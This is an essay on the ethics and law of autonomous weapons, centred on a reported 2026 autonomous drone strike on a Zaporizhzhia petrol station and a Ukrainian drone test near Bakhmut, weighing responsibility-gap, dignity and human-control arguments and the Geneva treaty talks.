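On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators say that nobody was steering it and that its software was supposed to choose what to hit. If they are right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone activates it. The officers who used Lavender at least had to approve each name. Some philosophers had argued long before the strike that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous weapon does.

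### What people chose and what the software chose

Most of what outsiders know comes from a New York Times investigation, which Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises. The drone, a mass-produced fixed-wing model called the Molniya, flew in a group of about six. Its operators reportedly programmed it to fly to the petrol station, where software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks would pick the exact target.

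According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) gave an early count of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

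The claim that the drone was autonomous rests on several findings, which support different parts of it.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No control antenna and no radio signals | Nobody steered the drone in flight | Whether it was simply flying to stored coordinates |
| A small Nvidia computer and a camera | The drone could analyse images on board | Whether it used them to choose targets or only to navigate |
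| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way by comparing them with the ground below | How it would choose a target on arrival |
| Code listing kinds of object to attack | The software could choose a target itself | What it had chosen, if anything, before it crashed |

The code is the most important evidence, because a drone without an antenna could be little more than a slow cruise missile. Ukrainian officials say the computer was not encrypted, so experts could read it. But Ukraine is a party to the war, and no independent laboratory is known to have examined the code. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its Jetson Orin model, but this does not show what they did. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, called the strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed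 civilians.

It is also unclear how much of the evidence comes from the drone that killed people. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the fatal one. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered computers both from this attack and from intact test drones, while The Insider mentions only other drones.

Reports from before the strike make the Ukrainian account more plausible. In UNIAN's *Плохой знак*, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, described a Molniya drone that had attacked a Ukrainian site with no antenna, only a camera and a computer. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* identifies a different circuit board in a recovered drone, so the Russians may have been testing more than one version.

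Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the software's choice of target may not have caused the deaths. The drone hit a building on the way to its target, as a missile flying to stored coordinates might have done, and nobody has suggested that the software mistook the people outside for propane tanks.

### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine had apparently used autonomous weapons to kill people two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had flown to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut in 2024, set to destroy whatever they found. Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* reports that they covered three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to full autonomy. The operators could not see video or intervene. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill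 Russian soldiers* (2026) quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." Piloted drones later inspected the area and showed that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

The evidence here is weaker than for Zaporizhzhia. There is no recording of the attack, and according to Головне в Україні's *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, Kokhanovskyy was not there. He also has a commercial interest in autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) mentions that he is building a battery of 64 drones to intercept other aircraft and wants Ukraine to relax its rule against full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. It sensibly prefaces its discussion of his claim's significance with "if true".

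If the test took place as he describes, the killing was more autonomous than in the Zaporizhzhia strike. People chose an area and left the drones' software to find the victims. A surrendering soldier would presumably have been killed too, since nobody was watching and the orders made no exception for surrender. But the Ukrainians chose a battlefield, where nearly everyone was likely to be a soldier, while the Russians chose a petrol station in a city.

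### Why there might be nobody to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold a machine's user responsible for misusing it and its manufacturer responsible for its defects. Matthias argued that this division of responsibility fails when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory. In one of his examples, a lift learns from experience how to serve an office tower, then strands an executive on the 34th floor, and he loses an important deal. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted what the lift would learn, and the building's owner used it properly, so neither had the control that responsibility requires.

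Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon are not responsible for its choices, because they can't predict or control them.
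3. The commander who sends it is not responsible either, because he doesn't choose its targets.
4. The weapon itself can't be responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
6. Therefore, armies may not use autonomous weapons.

In support of premise 2, Sparrow compares programmers with parents, who are not to blame for everything their grown-up children do. He adds that if programmers warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the responsibility passes to whoever used it anyway. According to premise 3, however, that person isn't responsible either. On this view, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon is like an officer whose soldier commits a murder that the officer neither ordered nor could have foreseen, except that the weapon, unlike the soldier, can't stand trial.

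Premise 4 is hard to dispute for present machines. Premises 2 and 3 depend on how much the weapon decides for itself, and the Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have decided very little. Its programmers reportedly trained it to attack propane tanks, so attacking one would have been what they wanted. There is also no sign that it kept learning in flight, as Matthias's lift did in use. Sparrow was writing about much more capable machines, and he accepted that armies could treat simpler ones like artillery, whose users are responsible for shells that go astray.

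### Sending a weapon nobody can predict

A natural reply to premise 3 is that commanders are responsible for using a weapon they can't predict. If a zookeeper lets a tiger loose in a shopping centre, he can't predict whom it will attack, but that unpredictability makes what he did worse. Someone who knowingly takes an unjustified risk is reckless, even if he can't foresee who will get hurt.

The risk also grows with repetition. If each flight over a city has a probability p of killing a civilian, and the flights are independent, the probability of at least one fatal flight in n is:

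1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each flight had a 2% risk of killing civilians, the operators of one drone could reasonably expect it to kill none. Over 100 flights, the chance of at least one fatal flight would be about 87%. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. The number of flights and their accident rate are unknown, but whoever ran the tests had much more reason to expect civilian deaths than the crew of a single drone.

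The choice of place makes the danger even easier to foresee. УНН's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) quotes the regional head as saying that the Russians had been attacking petrol stations in the city since the morning of 6 July. *Росія вдарила по АЗС у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reports that a strike on another station three days later killed one person and injured three. It is unclear whether those other attacks were autonomous, but they suggest that people had decided to attack petrol stations, where there are usually customers. A petrol station that supplies an army can be a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected civilian deaths.

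The legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz disagrees that existing law can deal with such cases. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), he asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is a weak moral defence of the operators, because a man who throws a grenade into a shop without looking hasn't selected a victim either.

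His argument about criminal law is stronger. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, and a prosecutor may find it hard to prove either when the drone kept no record of what it detected. However, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, so the obstacle isn't the same in every court. A state also has to compensate for violations by its armed forces whether or not anyone goes to prison. The gap that Castellanos-Jankiewicz identifies is therefore mainly in criminal liability, and lawmakers could narrow it by making the reckless use of such weapons a crime.

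### Commanders, crews and developers

Military law also has a doctrine of command responsibility, under which a commander is liable for crimes by his subordinates if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a drone can't commit one, so it suits autonomous weapons less well than it seems to. It could apply to the officers above the launch crew if the crew's decision to attack the petrol station was criminal. It would have to change to cover a strike like the one in Sparrow's example, in which the crew did nothing wrong.

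Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that responsibility for autonomous weapons can be shared along the chain of command and with developers, since each of them limits what the weapon can do. In Zaporizhzhia the division might look like this, although the last column is only an inference from the circumstances:

| Who | What they reportedly did | What they could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Made a general-purpose computer that is widely resold | That some might end up in weapons |
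| The software's developers | Trained it to recognise propane tanks | Attacks on fuel stores with people nearby |
| The launch crew | Programmed a route to a petrol station in a city | Civilians at the station or in the buildings around it |
| Their commanders | Ran or allowed the tests | Repeated crashes in populated streets |

Nvidia has the least to answer for. Its computer costs a few hundred dollars, and the company says it doesn't sell it in Russia and can't track every resale. The developers did more than write software that somebody else misused, which sets them apart from most programmers. The crew may have known little about how often the drone crashed. If Russia ever blamed only the crew, they would be in a "moral crumple zone", where people take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

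If ten people were each only slightly careless, it might be unfair to blame any of them for three deaths. Schulzke's reply therefore works better for Zaporizhzhia, where several people seem to have made serious choices, than for a weapon whose makers and users all made small, excusable mistakes.

### Whether a gap would matter

These replies don't address one kind of case. Suppose an army tests a weapon for years, uses it only where there are no civilians, and can stop it at any time. One day it kills a surrendering soldier because of a fault that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody was careless, so there may be nobody to blame. This kind of responsibility gap can arise only when everyone has been careful, and the less careful people are, the easier it is to find someone responsible.

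In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), the philosopher Peter Königs doubts that such a gap would be much of a problem. He says that people who worry about gaps need to explain more clearly when gaps arise and why they matter. He considers two reasons for concern, that gaps would have bad consequences and that they would break the rules of just war, and finds neither convincing.

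His doubt counts against premise 1. Sparrow defends the premise by saying that we owe our enemies enough respect to make sure someone answers for their deaths. This is plausible when a wrongdoer might escape responsibility, but much less so when nobody did wrong. If one army's weapons killed 100 civilians because people were careless, and another's killed 20 because of faults nobody could have foreseen, the first army would satisfy premise 1 more fully, but it would be strange to prefer it.

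The worry about consequences is harder to dismiss. Commanders who expect no blame may become less careful, and officials can call a failure unforeseeable when they didn't test for it. The Robodebt officials concealed what they knew for a long time. But that is a reason to require records and investigations, because an army that keeps its test results and orders will find it much harder to claim that a responsibility gap exists.

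### The objection from dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if somebody always took responsibility and the machine never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial killings, argued in a 2013 report that a decision to kill should come from a human being who deliberates about it. Peter Asaro had made a related argument in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He compared killing in war with a criminal trial, in which we wouldn't let a machine pass sentence however accurate it was, because justice requires a person to consider the case. Their shared idea can be put like this:

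1. It violates a person's dignity to kill him unless someone has considered whether there is good enough reason to kill him.
2. A machine can detect that someone fits a description, but it can't consider reasons.
3. When an autonomous weapon chooses a victim, no human being considers them either.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the people it chooses to kill, even when it chooses correctly.

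The Bakhmut test fits this argument almost exactly. One academic who spoke to New Scientist called it a theft of human dignity, Tom's Hardware reports. The argument fits Zaporizhzhia less well, because the software there was reportedly looking for propane tanks. Neither a person nor a machine had decided to kill the three people who died. Their families have a powerful complaint about an attack on a petrol station among homes, but it would be just as strong if a person had been flying the drone.

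The main difficulty is that premise 1 implies that much ordinary warfare is wrong. An artillery crew that shells a trench doesn't consider the men in it one by one, and the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that being killed by an autonomous weapon is no more undignified than being killed by other weapons. Heyns and Asaro could answer that the gunners have at least considered whether to attack that trench at that moment. But the Ukrainians had also considered whether to attack that stretch of the front. If such general deliberation is enough, premise 3 is false of Bakhmut, and if it isn't, most artillery fire is wrong as well.

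There may be a middle position. When a shell lands among soldiers who have just begun to surrender, the gunners usually couldn't have known. An army that sends a machine to hunt individuals puts it close enough to detect a man surrendering, but makes it unable to treat his surrender as a reason to spare him. This is a more specific insult than killing from a distance, and it supports a ban on weapons that hunt people more strongly than a ban on weapons that hunt missiles or tanks.

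It is also uncertain how much dignity people gain from human deliberation. In Kabul, the strike cell thought about Zemari Ahmadi for eight hours and was wrong about nearly everything he did. To justify a ban by appeal to dignity alone, its supporters would have to show that a considered killing is enough better than an automatic one to justify some additional deaths. They haven't shown this, and it is hard to see how they could.

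### Arkin's case for machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, it doesn't get angry or tired, and it can be designed to refuse an unlawful order. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them.

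Arkin had good evidence that soldiers often fall short. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about 10% admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property needlessly. Fewer than half agreed that they should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect. He also cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's instruments showed the airliner climbing, but members of the crew, who expected an attack, reported that it was descending.

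The war in Ukraine provides more evidence that human control can fail to protect civilians. Short-range drones killed 111 civilians and injured 710 near the front in July 2026, according to UN figures in Meduza's *437 civilians dead, 2,610 hurt* (2026). The head of the UN's monitoring mission points out in UNOG Newsroom's *UN human rights spokesperson Thameen Al Kheetan and Danielle Bell* that the pilots can see their targets in real time. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone units had deliberately hunted civilians in and around Kherson. A pilot's ability to deliberate does not protect a man cycling home if the pilot sees him and decides to kill him anyway.

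None of this shows that autonomous drones would do better. The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people and piloted drones killed 111, but we can't compare deaths per flight without knowing how many flights of each kind there were. The cruelty of some pilots also supports Arkin less than it seems to. An army that orders its pilots to hunt civilians would hardly install an ethical governor, and its machines would carry out orders that a human pilot might occasionally refuse.

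Arkin's argument needs the further premise that machines can distinguish soldiers from civilians at least as well as people can, in the places where armies would use them. How well a machine does this depends heavily on who is there. Suppose a weapon recognises 95% of soldiers and wrongly identifies 5% of civilians as soldiers, and then attacks everyone it has identified:

| Place | Soldiers | Civilians | Soldiers attacked | Civilians attacked | Civilian share of those attacked |
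|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 100 | 2 | 95 | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| City district | 20 | 980 | 19 | 49 | 72% |

A weapon that is tolerable at the front could be intolerable in a city. To keep civilians to 10% of those it attacks in the city, the weapon could mistake no more than about one civilian in 460 for a soldier. It would also have to stay that accurate while the enemy tried to fool it. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia now prop plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Armies could disguise soldiers too, and a machine trained to see through the disguise might start to attack civilians who look like the disguised soldiers.

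Arkin doesn't claim that present machines are good enough, and he has supported a moratorium until they are. His argument is best read as a case against a permanent ban. To use it to justify a particular weapon, an army would have to publish, or at least share, results from realistic tests that include surrendering soldiers, children carrying toys and people trying to deceive the machine. It would also have to count the extra attacks that cheap weapons make possible. Opponents who base their case on civilian deaths would likewise have to say whether they would accept a machine that passed. If they wouldn't, their real objection is about dignity or responsibility.

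### What counts as human control

Much of the diplomacy concerns "meaningful human control", the requirement that people understand and direct a use of force well enough to be answerable for it. The British organisation Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013. The requirement excludes pressing a button without knowing what will happen, but it doesn't specify how much a person must know or how late they must be able to intervene.

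In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define meaningful human control more exactly with two conditions. The first, which they call tracking, is that a system must respond to the morally relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both what the system can do and that they are responsible for it.

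The Bakhmut test may meet the second condition, if the people who launched the drones knew what the drones would do, but it fails the first because the drones couldn't respond to a surrender. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to fail the first as well. It might respond to a propane tank, but there is no sign that it could abort an attack because people were standing beside one. Someone can therefore be responsible for a weapon without controlling it, and having someone to blame doesn't make the weapon acceptable.

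The United States has preferred different wording, and the 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have argued that manual control isn't always an advantage, since a guided missile can carry out a commander's intention more precisely than an unguided one. They are right, but "appropriate" can cover almost anything. A Russian officer could say his judgement was appropriate because he exercised it when he chose the petrol station. Diplomats in Geneva have tried to combine the two ideas in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

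Armies are developing these weapons partly because jamming cuts the radio link a person would need to supervise an attack. A drone that needed permission for its final dive would fail over much of Ukraine. Control therefore has to come largely before launch, through limits on where the weapon may go, for how long, and what it may attack. For example, confining a drone to an empty stretch of sea and letting it attack only warships leaves little for its software to get wrong. But limits set in advance can't account for a family that arrives after launch, so an army shouldn't send a weapon that needs supervision into a city street it can't watch.

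Anthony King of the University of Exeter thinks that keeping people involved is currently more effective in combat as well as more ethical, Главком reports. If he is right, armies would lose less by accepting limits on autonomy than they fear, at least until the technology improves or jamming gets worse.

### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. In November 2026 the convention's review conference met in Geneva and gave states two more years to develop an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. This is some progress, because the previous mandate covered only the "elements" of an instrument, but it misses the UN Secretary-General's target of a binding treaty by 2026.

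Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people can't adequately predict. The rules would allow other autonomous weapons only within strict limits, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature, away from civilians, with a person able to intervene. The Bakhmut drones would be illegal under these rules. The Zaporizhzhia drone would be too, because a petrol station is not military by nature and nobody could call the drone back.

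More than 120 states have supported negotiating a binding treaty. Castellanos-Jankiewicz, writing the week before the conference, also wanted companies that build the weapons to be liable, and complained that the experts' draft gave them no responsibility. He thought the draft dealt poorly with drones that lose contact, because people would then be responsible only for what they did before launch. That would be less of a weakness if a treaty banned launching such drones towards populated places.

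Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law makes a new treaty unnecessary. The United States has also resisted binding rules, preferring existing law and each state's own policies, and in late 2025 both countries voted against a General Assembly resolution meant to move the talks towards negotiations. They are right that existing law already forbids attacks on civilians with any weapon. But it doesn't specify how much testing an autonomous weapon needs or where an army may release one, the matters on which commanders can most easily claim to have acted reasonably.

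The convention works by consensus, so any member can block an agreement in 2028. If that happens, supporters could negotiate elsewhere without the objectors, as countries did to produce the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines. Russia and the United States never joined that treaty, though for years the United States largely followed its main rules. But in 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack.
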